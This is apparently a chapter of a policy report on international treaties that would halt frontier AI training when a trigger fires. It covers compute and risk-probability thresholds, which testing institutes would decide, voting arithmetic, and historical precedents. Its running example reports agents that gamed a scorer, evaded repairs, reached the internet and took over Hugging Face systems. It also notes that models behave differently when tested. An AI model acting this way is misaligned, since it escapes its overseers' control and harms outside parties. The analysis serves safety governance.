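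It is much harder to measure how fast safeguards are improving. Safety research has no equivalent of task length, so comparing its pace with that of capabilities would depend on judgement. The companies hold the best data on automated research, and they could keep their strongest models internal or count an AI-run project as human work because a person approved it. Fast progress can also be harmless, since a model that quickly becomes better at mathematics might not be any harder to shut down.

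A speed trigger might have fired before the July attack, on evidence such as METR's forecast that rogue deployments would soon become more robust, though it would not have reacted to the attack itself. The speed of progress also affects where the other triggers should be set. An ability that doubles every eight months grows by about 70% in six months. If testing, consultation and a decision take six months, a capability trigger must be set low enough that the ability can grow by 70% without passing the dangerous level.

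### A compute threshold

A compute threshold could take effect before training starts. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP marks models as posing a systemic risk and gives their developers extra duties, but crossing it does not stop training. The experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues largely agreed, with a score of 1.20, that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable. They were divided on using it even to select systems for closer examination, with respondents from companies slightly against (−0.17) and the others in favor (0.79).

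More efficient algorithms and later training weaken any compute threshold, and the July incident revealed another problem. OpenAI described its prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. A threshold that stopped the prototype would probably have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol too, long before anyone saw the behavior. The agents that drove the incident also used an extremely large amount of reasoning, and a limit on training compute does not count the computation a model uses while it works.

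These problems matter less when compute only determines which developers the institutes must examine, as in the Observatory's 2025 provisions. A compute threshold that triggers a halt becomes a fixed limit like the one in MIRI's draft.

### An estimated probability of catastrophe

A probability trigger addresses the danger most directly. The TIME article sets its limit for exemption from the halt at a 0.002% risk of losing control per year, which it describes as the safety threshold that people accept for nuclear reactors. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites a US regulatory goal of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation, or 0.01% per year, which is five times looser. Core damage is also a much smaller disaster than losing control of AI, since a damaged core may release little radiation outside the plant.

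Nobody could demonstrate either figure from experience. If a system has a probability *p* of causing the event in any year, the chance of seeing *n* system-years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% after about 3/*p* system-years, so being 95% confident that the true rate is below *p* takes that many system-years without the event. This is known as the rule of three. The nuclear goal would require 30,000 system-years without a loss of control, and 0.002% would require 150,000, which would take ten frontier systems 15,000 years.

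Running 150,000 copies of one model for a year would not solve this, because the copies would not be independent trials. They share the same weights and therefore the same faults, and the July incident showed that agents can influence one another. The model would also have to operate for a year before anyone knew whether it was safe enough to do so.

The figure therefore has to come from argument and models, as it does for nuclear plants. Engineers split a reactor accident into a chain of smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or a broken pump, estimate how often each occurs, and combine the results. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on LessWrong, recommends this approach for AI because it makes analysts write down assumptions that others can check. A commenter on the post objected that the structure of the model contributes much more to the estimate in the nuclear case. For loss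 of control, most of the inputs would be experts' guesses, and we would learn little by multiplying them.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to set thresholds in cybersecurity. These are diagrams of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on those leading to it. When a test shows that a model has become better at finding software flaws, analysts can update the probability of finding one and recalculate the chance of a successful attack. The method suits cybersecurity fairly well because real attacks provide data. Analysts studying loss of control have data from near misses, such as the July incident, but no record of an actual loss of control.

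A probability trigger can be compared with expert forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 that kills more than 10% of humanity. The median answer was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Spread over five years, this is about 0.016% or 0.2% per year, which is 8 or 100 times the figure in TIME. The forecast includes deliberate misuse, so the part due to loss of control would be smaller. However, the experts answered in May and June, before the Hugging Face attack, so they might give higher estimates now.

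These forecasts are for the whole world, but the limit in TIME is for one model. If developers ran thirty models that each just met the limit, and their risks were independent, the total risk would be about 0.06% per year. The slow-progress forecast is within that total, but the rapid-progress forecast is more than three times as high. With thirty models at the nuclear goal, the total would be 0.3% per year, and even the rapid-progress forecast would be within it. But the chance of losing control within fifty years would then be 14%, compared with 3% under the stricter limit. A treaty that limits the risk per model would therefore also need to limit the total risk.

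The answer changes again with the definition of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an expert survey in which catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. For 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, the experts put the probability of such harm within five years at 10% or more. Ten percent over five years is about 2% per year, a thousand times the figure in TIME. Anyone who wanted to prevent or provoke a halt could strongly influence the estimate by choosing the panel and wording the question. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues strongly expected companies to play down risks to stay below such thresholds (1.44). Their average answer was exactly zero when asked whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a system's release.

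### What evaluations can establish

Whatever the trigger, an institute will rely heavily on evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe because the science was still too young, though they could provide a snapshot of its capabilities and weaknesses. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the result considerably, and testers cannot anticipate every way in which a system might cause harm. A high score also does not prove that a system is dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports a suggestion by the researcher Luca Righetti that testers first ask what result would convince policymakers and the public that a pause was justified, and then design a practical test that could produce it.

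Since then, evaluators' access to models has improved more than the certainty of their conclusions. For its 2026 report, METR received the companies' most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how the companies used and monitored them. This let it examine whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to escape control, whereas earlier tests had mostly covered the means. But METR let each company leave the project without public notice, and it held back some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. A treaty could replace this voluntary access with a legal right.

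Recent models often identify a situation as a likely test and can change their behavior when they do, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Bad results are still informative, as the July incident shows, although that evaluation itself put outsiders at risk. Institutes that test for loss of control will need better containment than OpenAI had.

### Whether the condition has already been met

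OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August. No rival had to pause. Amodei thought that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

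On the other hand, the agents were trying to get a better test score, made little effort to hide from people, and could not continue once OpenAI stopped their runs. Some refused to take part. OpenAI had also left out safeguards it already used elsewhere, so part of the failure was ordinary negligence, which a company can fix without a worldwide halt.

Under the Observatory's 2025 provisions, an institute could reasonably have found the prototype's risk unacceptable and had its development paused. The case for stopping all frontier training, as in the TIME version, is weaker, mainly because OpenAI still had control, although that control had weakened badly. OpenAI's repairs in early July failed within days because agents rebuilt their message board and found new routes to the internet. Its later measures, which included stopping the runs and locking away the prototype's weights, ended the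 attack.

A trigger based on failed correction would be closer to the meaning of loss of control than a list of abilities, and the company's logs would provide evidence for it. Drafters could set it at the first failed repair, which would have stopped training in July, or at the failure of a full shutdown, when it might be too late for anyone to carry out the halt. Cotra's warning is a reason to choose the earlier point. These agents were trying to fool a scorer, and she doubts that a swarm trying to fool people would leave such clear evidence.

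## Who declares the trigger, and by what vote

Somebody has to decide whether a model has met the trigger. The Existential Risk Observatory would leave this to the AI safety institutes. In TIME it argued that they have specialized skill in testing models and that, as public bodies, they are independent of the mostly private companies that build AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites Merlin Stein and colleagues, who studied auditing in other high-risk industries. Private auditors can run standardized tests that need only a customer's access to a model. Tests for critical risks may require access to the model's inner workings, so Stein and colleagues would reserve these tests for public auditors with security clearances.

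Public institutes have the expertise, at least in Britain. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), many countries wanted to learn from the British institute after it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. The independence of public institutes is more doubtful. Their budgets come from governments rather than companies, but a government may have its own reasons to want training to continue.

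### The institutes in late 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organization inside a government department and has no statute of its own, so ministers can change its task without a vote in Parliament. They did so in February 2025, when they changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and dropped bias and free speech from its work. Until the end of September 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This gave the institute a direct way to warn the prime minister, but it could also make it harder to raise an unwelcome alarm.

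Parliament has less influence. A House of Commons committee asked in July to meet the institute and waited almost two months for an answer. The reply proposed a date when members would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) told the institute's director that Parliament did not expect public institutions to work this way.

The institute cannot force a developer to hand over a model. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful developers in its 2024 manifesto, but two years later Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, was still urging the government to deliver them. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to the AI minister, committee chair Chi Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face. She also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser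 to the prime minister, intended to keep chairing a public research-funding agency while lobbying for Anthropic. That agency does not judge models, but officials who do might hope for similar jobs with developers.

Access to unreleased models was unreliable throughout 2026. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organizations to have had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By then President Trump had banned foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models on security grounds, and the British government lobbied for an exemption (Ingham, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*, 2026).

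*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic did not give the institute its new Mythos 5.1, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that later that month the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British tested them, "because they're American companies". By 12 October the institute was evaluating the latest models, following work with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Its ability to judge an American model thus depended on the goodwill of the company and the US government, and both would lose from a halt.

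The American institute is weaker still. It is a division of the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute now fills in. The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings, while others think the connection might bring the center more money and prominence.

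American companies also submit to tests voluntarily. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework the White House completed in August covers hacking ability. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the government had still not published it in September, so outsiders could not check what result would count as alarming.

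Representative Sam Liccardo wants to give the center more authority and protect it from political influence. *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* (Liccardo, 2026) describes his planned bill, under which the center would identify the industry's best safety practices and models that met them would be protected from liability under state law. This would give companies a reason to cooperate. But the center would rank models against one another, and the safest model on the market could still be too dangerous to train further.

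The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025. The Commission chooses the office's head, but only the EU's legislators can change the Act, so the office's mandate is better protected than those of the British and American bodies. The Act exempts models for purely military use and mostly applies once a developer puts a model on the European market, so it might not cover a research prototype like the one behind the July attack.

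In TIME, the Observatory listed China among the countries with an institute. It corrected this in its 2025 paper, saying that China had no official national institute and that five institutions together performed similar functions. Two of these, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also train large models, so public status does not distinguish testers from developers in China. In February 2025, several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country abroad, but it is a network with no regulatory powers. A treaty would need the Chinese government to name a body that could examine Chinese models, including military ones, and report unwelcome results to foreigners.

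Japan's institute, founded in 2024 within a government-affiliated technology agency, had a few dozen staff in 2025. Japan's 2025 AI law calls for companies to cooperate but sets no penalties, so the institute sees unreleased models only if their developers agree. The international network of institutes, which started in November 2024 with ten members, lets the institutes compare methods but cannot make decisions that bind them. China was not a founding member.

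### Other candidates

A council of the treaty's member states would have more authority, because its members control the agencies that would have to enforce a halt. It could also legitimately decide how much risk is acceptable, which is not a technical question. But its members would be voting on restrictions for their own companies and armies, and councils tend to be slow. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's draft treaty would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute threshold, whereas Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler thought such thresholds might need revision every couple of months. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took only four days to get from a new message board to administrator-level access at Hugging Face. The emergency rule in MIRI's draft would let the director-general act before the council voted.

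An independent scientific panel would be harder for any one government to control. The United Nations General Assembly created one in 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. But it summarizes existing research in annual reports and may not prescribe policy, and its members have no right to examine unreleased models. The EU AI Act's arrangement is more useful. Its panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the office decides what to do. The World Health Organization's emergency committees also advise an official who makes the decision. A panel under an AI treaty could have the right to start the procedure and publish its advice, so that a council could not quietly ignore it.

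An automatic rule would trigger a halt without a vote. For example, the treaty might require one whenever a model copies itself to an outside server and survives an attempt to delete it. Companies and governments would have nobody to lobby on the day of the result. But somebody would still choose the model's tools, instructions and testing time, which can decide the result, as OpenAI's ExploitGym tests showed, so the lobbying would shift to those choices. Drafters would also miss some dangers. Probably nobody would have written a rule about agents that risk failing their own tasks to learn how a scorer works.

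An automatic rule would work better as a default. A specified result could start a short pause, which would continue unless a majority of the council voted to end it, so delays or absences on the council would prolong the pause instead of preventing it.

Evaluators embedded in companies have the best access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff would have access similar to employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the METR staff's reports but cannot veto them. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

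Someone who works inside a company may notice trouble early. An outside institute that received only the finished model would not have seen the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged in May. But METR and the others are inside because the companies invited them, whereas bank examiners have legal powers. OpenAI's right to ask for a delay might be harmless for a research report but disastrous for a warning. METR works at both companies, which helps it compare them, but a weakness in its methods could affect both. The Chinese government would also have little reason to accept a halt based on the judgment of evaluators that American companies had chosen.

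A treaty could give evaluators a legal right to the access they already have and require them to report to the deciding authority at the same time as they report to the company. The institutes or the council would still have to vote on the evidence.

### Three institutes, three voting rules

Suppose three institutes examine each new model. Each catches 80% of the dangerous models and raises a false alarm about 10% of the harmless ones. One model in twenty is dangerous, and the institutes make their mistakes independently.

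With these figures, only about 30% of a single institute's alarms are correct. Of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the institute flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless models, so 40 of its 135 alarms are correct. Although the institute is fairly accurate, most of its alarms are false because most of the models are harmless.

The results for three institutes depend on how many must agree to trigger a halt. If any one of them can trigger it, they catch 99% of dangerous models, because all three miss the same model in only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. They also raise false alarms on 27% of harmless models, because all three correctly pass a harmless model in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of cases. The same method gives the figures for the other rules.

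| Who must raise the alarm | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models halted | Chance that a halt is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one institute | 99% | 27% | 16% |
| Two of the three | 90% | 3% | 63% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% | 96% |

Among 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous, letting any one institute trigger a halt misses less than one dangerous model but stops about 257 harmless ones. Majority voting misses 5 dangerous models and stops 27 harmless ones. Requiring unanimity stops only one harmless model but misses 24 dangerous ones.

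False alarms matter more when one alarm stops all frontier training, as in the TIME version. If the institutes judged twenty harmless models in a year, majority voting would have a 43% chance of causing at least one false general halt. That chance would fall to 2% if the vote had to be unanimous, but a false halt would be nearly certain if any one institute could trigger it. The 2025 provisions can use a more sensitive rule because they pause one model at a time.

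The calculation also assumes that the institutes vote honestly. If one government forbids its institute to raise an alarm, no halt can happen under unanimity. Under majority voting, both of the other institutes must raise the alarm, so they catch 64% of dangerous models instead of 90%. If one institute always raises the alarm to slow its rivals, a majority still catches 96% of dangerous models, but false alarms rise from 3% to 19%. Majority voting is less accurate in both cases but still works, which is a good reason to prefer it when the American center's staff answer to the White House.

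The choice of members also matters. If the three votes belonged to the United States, Britain and China, China would face two allies who could outvote it, one of which had needed the other's permission to test the models. If only the United States and China voted and both had to agree, they would catch 64% of dangerous models even if each followed its institute's advice. Adding institutes from countries without frontier companies would make the vote harder to capture, if those institutes had the skill and access to reach their own conclusions.

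### Shared methods

The institutes do not make independent mistakes. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The UK government said when it announced an agreement with Australia that its institute shares best practice with research bodies across the world's major economies. Reuters reported that Britain would publish its methods for evaluating models at the institutes' July 2026 meeting. This cooperation helps weaker institutes and makes results comparable, but institutes that use the same test will all miss whatever it fails to detect. A model that recognizes the test and behaves well during it could fool all three.

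Suppose that the three institutes rely on the same test and reach the same answer in half of all cases, and work independently as before in the other half. A unanimous vote then catches about 66% of dangerous models (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 51%), and its false alarm rate rises from 0.1% to about 5%. A unanimous alarm is now right 41% of the time, down from 96%. Majority voting catches 85% of dangerous models and halts 6% of harmless ones, and its alarms are also right about 41% of the time, down from 63%. If the institutes always used the same test, all three voting rules would give the same results as a single institute.

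Mutual recognition of results could produce the same problem. If the other institutes accept an American report on an American military model, all three votes rest on one test.

Institutes could reduce the overlap by dividing the work. One could test what a model does, another could study its internal activity, and a third could check the developer's logs for signs that agents had evaded control. They could agree on how to report results while keeping some tests secret from one another, and vote before seeing each other's findings. This would cost more than all running the same test. But if three institutes share half their judgements, making them more different would help more than adding a fourth that uses the same methods.

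### The cost of each mistake

Accuracy alone cannot show which voting rule is best, because the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *C* the cost of a needless halt, and *D* the loss from a missed danger. If the authority halts training, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it lets training continue, the expected cost is *pD*. Halting is better when

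*pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

which is the same as *p*(*C* + *D*) > *C*, or

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *D*).

If a needless halt and a missed danger are equally harmful, the authority should halt when danger is more likely than not. The threshold falls to a 9% probability of danger if missing a danger is ten times as harmful as halting needlessly, and to 1% if it is a hundred times as harmful.

The 16% in the table is the average probability of danger across all cases in which at least one of the three institutes raises the alarm. If one raises it and the other two find nothing, the formula gives a probability of only 2%.

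| Institutes raising the alarm | Probability that the model is dangerous | Halt if a missed danger costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06% | 1,700 times a needless halt |
| One | 2% | 48 times a needless halt |
| Two | 43% | 1.3 times a needless halt |
| Three | 96% | 0.04 times a needless halt |

Majority voting is therefore the best of the three rules if a missed danger is between 1.3 and 48 times as harmful as a needless halt. Above 48, one institute's alarm should be enough to halt training. Above about 1,700, the authority should halt training even when all three institutes find nothing, because their tests miss too much for a clear result to make continuing safe enough.

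The choice of rule thus depends mainly on how bad loss of control would be. People who expect it to end in human extinction will set *D* at many thousands of times *C*, so by this reasoning they should favor an immediate halt. Those who expect an expensive but recoverable accident have reason to wait for two institutes to agree. The exemption limit of 0.002% per year in TIME is the right threshold if losing control is about 50,000 times as bad as a needless year without frontier training.

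Governments would disagree about *C* as well. The country with the leading companies has the most to lose from a halt, while one that is behind might welcome it. *C* also grows with the length of the halt, and each false alarm makes governments less likely to obey the next alarm. *D* should count only the loss that a halt could prevent. If a halt has a 50% chance of preventing the loss, the threshold becomes *C*/(*C* + 0.5*D*), which rises from 9% to 17% when *D* is ten times *C*.

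How probable loss of control must be before training halts is a political judgement, and scientists have no special authority to make it. This favors dividing the decision between states and the institutes that assess the risk, much as the design by Cass-Beggs and colleagues separates a council from a commission. States could agree on the threshold probability when they sign the treaty, before they know whose model will reach it. The institutes would then report their probabilities instead of voting yes or no, which would also use more of the evidence, because a vote counts an institute that is 51% sure the same as one that is 99% sure.

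A short pause has a lower *C* than a general halt, so it should need less evidence. One institute's alarm could stop work on a model for a few weeks while the other institutes tested it by different methods. A general halt would require at least two alarms. In the example, the short pause would affect 27% of harmless models, so it would have to be brief enough for companies to tolerate.

### The burden of proof

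When an institute's results are inconclusive, whether training halts depends on who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil, like Bengio and colleagues, would put that burden on developers, who would ideally show that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions. Miotti and Wasil concede that this is not yet possible and suggest that regulators might rely on broader risk assessments instead.

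Suppose each institute's result is inconclusive 40% of the time, whether or not the model is dangerous, and otherwise as accurate as before. Each institute then raises an alarm about 48% of dangerous models and clears 12%. It raises an alarm about 6% of harmless models and clears 54%. A decision again requires agreement from two of the three institutes.

If the institutes bear the burden of proof, training stops only when two of them flag the model as dangerous. This rule halts 47% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones. If developers bear the burden, training continues only when two institutes clear the model. With the same tests and number of votes, this rule halts 96% of dangerous models but also 44% of harmless ones. With these figures, it is better to put the burden on developers if missing a dangerous model is more than about 17 times as bad as halting a harmless one.

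The burden of proof also affects how companies behave. When a halt requires proof of danger, a developer can protect itself by giving the institutes little time, few records or no model. Anthropic's decision not to submit Mythos 5.1 to the British institute would have had no consequence under such a rule. If training needs clearance to continue, withholding a model stops the developer's work, so developers have a reason to fund better tests and open their records.

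The objection is that developers might never be able to meet the burden. In the earlier example with three conclusive results, a model that all three institutes cleared still had a 0.06% chance of being dangerous. Taken as a yearly risk, that is almost thirty times the limit in TIME. No model could qualify for the exemption through tests of that quality, so the treaty would in practice ban all training above its compute threshold.

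This question became less hypothetical on 30 November 2026, when the British institute published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. It also believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The letter did not find any particular model dangerous, so it would not trigger a halt if the institutes bore the burden of proof. If developers bore it, the warnings would be a strong reason to stop them from training such systems now. Burnham responded by seeking a G20 agreement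 in 2027, but acknowledged that the world could not wait for that year's summit to act.

Drafters could let the burden of proof shift to the developer. During the dormant period, training would continue unless an institute raised an alarm or a developer refused access. Either event would pause training of the model, and the developer would then have to convince two of the three institutes before resuming. Developers would no longer gain by refusing access, and an inconclusive result would stop training only after an alarm or a refusal. But a dangerous model that fooled all three institutes would never face the stricter standard, and this could happen often if the institutes shared their methods.

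## How earlier trigger-activated agreements worked when tested

States have made other agreements whose main duty applied only after a trigger. Events have since tested some of them, including agreements on nuclear inspections, epidemics, battleships and public debt. The important details in each case are the trigger, who could declare it, who could block it, how long activation took, and whether the parties then kept their promises.

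### UN sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. In return, the United Nations lifted its sanctions. The Western governments wanted the sanctions to return if Iran broke the deal, but restoring them through a new Security Council resolution would have required nine of fifteen votes, and Russia or China could have vetoed it.

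The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) let any state in the Iran nuclear deal notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. If none passed, six earlier sanctions resolutions would apply again from midnight after the thirtieth day. Because the Council voted on continuing the relief rather than on reimposing sanctions, a veto could bring the sanctions back but could not block them. This procedure became known as snapback.

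A single government could activate the trigger by giving notice that it believed the deal had been breached. It did not have to prove the breach, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored the deal, did not have to confirm it.

The first attempt to use snapback failed because of a dispute over who could trigger it. The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, and the Council's president took no action. When the United States announced a month later that the sanctions were back, hardly any government applied them.

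France, Germany and Britain had never left the Iran nuclear deal. On 28 August 2025, they notified the UN Security Council that Iran was not meeting its commitments. The Council voted on 19 September on whether to continue the sanctions relief, and Mishra (2025) reported that only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan supported it. Nine members voted against and two abstained, so the resolution failed without a veto. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

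The procedure ran on schedule once it started, but the E3 had waited years before starting it. According to the E3's *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025), Iran began to break the limits in May 2019, more than six years before the notification. The UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) cites IAEA findings that Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, against a limit of 3.67%, and that its stockpile was nearly 50 times the permitted 202.8 kilograms.

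The three governments had reasons to wait. Iran had announced in 2015 that it would stop honoring the deal if sanctions returned, so snapback would end whatever cooperation remained. They could also use it only once, and the threat was more useful in negotiations than carrying it out. They finally had to decide because the resolution was due to lapse on 18 October 2025. Snapback had a 30-day countdown, so the E3 had to start it by mid-September. In early August, the E3 (2025) gave Iran until the end of the month to reach a settlement or accept an extension.

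China, Iran and Russia called the notification null and void, arguing that the deal's dispute procedure had not been completed and that the E3 had broken their own commitments. The E3 answered that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and had followed the resolution exactly. Nobody had the power to issue a binding ruling on the disagreement. On 26 September China and Russia proposed a six-month extension, which also failed by four votes to nine. The Russian representative said afterwards, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025).

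Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, but they could block the work of enforcing them. The restored resolutions provided for a panel of experts to monitor violations, but Council members had to appoint it by consensus and never agreed. In September 2026, a day after the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council for non-compliance, other Council members tried to revive the sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). A week later, eleven members voted to extend the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the extension (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Russia argued that the whole matter had left the Council's agenda when the resolution expired (Anadolu, 2026, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*).

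### Emergency declarations by the World Health Organization

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country and give one official, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), the power to declare the trigger, a "public health emergency of international concern". This is an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The director-general must first consult the affected country and a committee of outside experts, but neither can block the decision. A declaration takes effect the same day, but it obliges governments to do very little because the recommendations that come with it are not binding.

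Even so, the declaration for Ebola came late. WHO publicly reported the outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. In late June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days after the first report, by which time the affected countries had counted 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. Internal documents that the Associated Press published in 2015 showed that senior officials had discussed a declaration in early June but feared that the affected countries would see it as hostile and that it would hurt their economies.

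The independent panel that reviewed WHO's response in 2015 called the delay unjustifiable. It also found that nearly a quarter of member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that went beyond WHO's advice. Such bans punish a country for reporting an outbreak, which gives other countries a reason not to report theirs. The declaration did help bring in aid. Within six weeks, the United States announced it would send about 3,000 troops to support the response.

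With COVID-19, WHO moved much faster. It learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The expert committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split over whether to declare an emergency. Several members thought it was too early, partly because the regulations allowed only a full emergency or nothing. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, followed the advice to wait, then reconvened the committee a week later and declared an emergency on 30 January. China then had 7,711 confirmed cases, and 18 other countries had 83 between them.

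Many governments nevertheless did little until March. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency about a week earlier, but it put more weight on what governments did afterwards and called February 2020 a lost month. Governments paid more attention on 11 March, when Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic, although that word had no legal force under the regulations.

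WHO's members amended the regulations in June 2024. The United States rejected the amendments, but they took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not. The amendments created a second level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that has spread widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The 2015 panel had suggested an intermediate level below the existing alarm, so that WHO could warn countries sooner without declaring a full emergency, but negotiators added a higher level. This may make governments take the worst outbreaks more seriously, but it does not help a director-general who hesitates to sound the first alarm. The short pause of a single model discussed earlier would be closer to the intermediate level the panel suggested.

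### The escalator clause of 1936

Britain, France and the United States signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* in London in March 1936. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a caliber of 14 inches. Japan had walked out of the negotiations, and the others feared that it would build larger ships while they kept to the limits.

Under the Second London Naval Treaty of 1936, the 14-inch limit on battleship guns would automatically rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy, the two major naval powers that had not signed, failed to accept it by 1 April 1937. This trigger needed no vote or intelligence gathering, since anyone could see whether the two countries had agreed. Japan did not agree, and the limit rose.

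Under Article 25, the escalator clause, a party could depart from the size limits if a country outside the treaty authorized, built or acquired a ship that exceeded them. This trigger was much harder to observe. The party had to notify the others, state its reasons and consult them. After three months any party could depart, and no other party could veto it.

In February 1938 the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament of "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building oversized ships or intended to. The three governments sent Japan notes on 5 February demanding explicit assurances and saying they would otherwise resume their freedom of action (Hansard, 1938). Japan refused a week later. It objected that the notes implied it was breaking treaties it had never signed, according to *Details Refused*, a newspaper report from Tokyo.

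The three governments had no proof that any outside power had exceeded the limits. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* reports that, at a meeting in London on 1 March, the French representative said his government could not confirm the construction. The British thought it best to invoke the clause at once and hold talks during the three months before it took effect. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull (1938), admitted on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a breach. President Roosevelt approved and initialed the telegram.

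Hull would have preferred Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstance and required no proof about a foreign ship. But as worded, that article only freed a party from its announced building program for the year, so it could hardly have justified larger battleships. Hull agreed to use Article 25. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he suggested getting around the lack of evidence by telling the other parties that Japan's refusal to give information left "no alternative" but to accept the reports.

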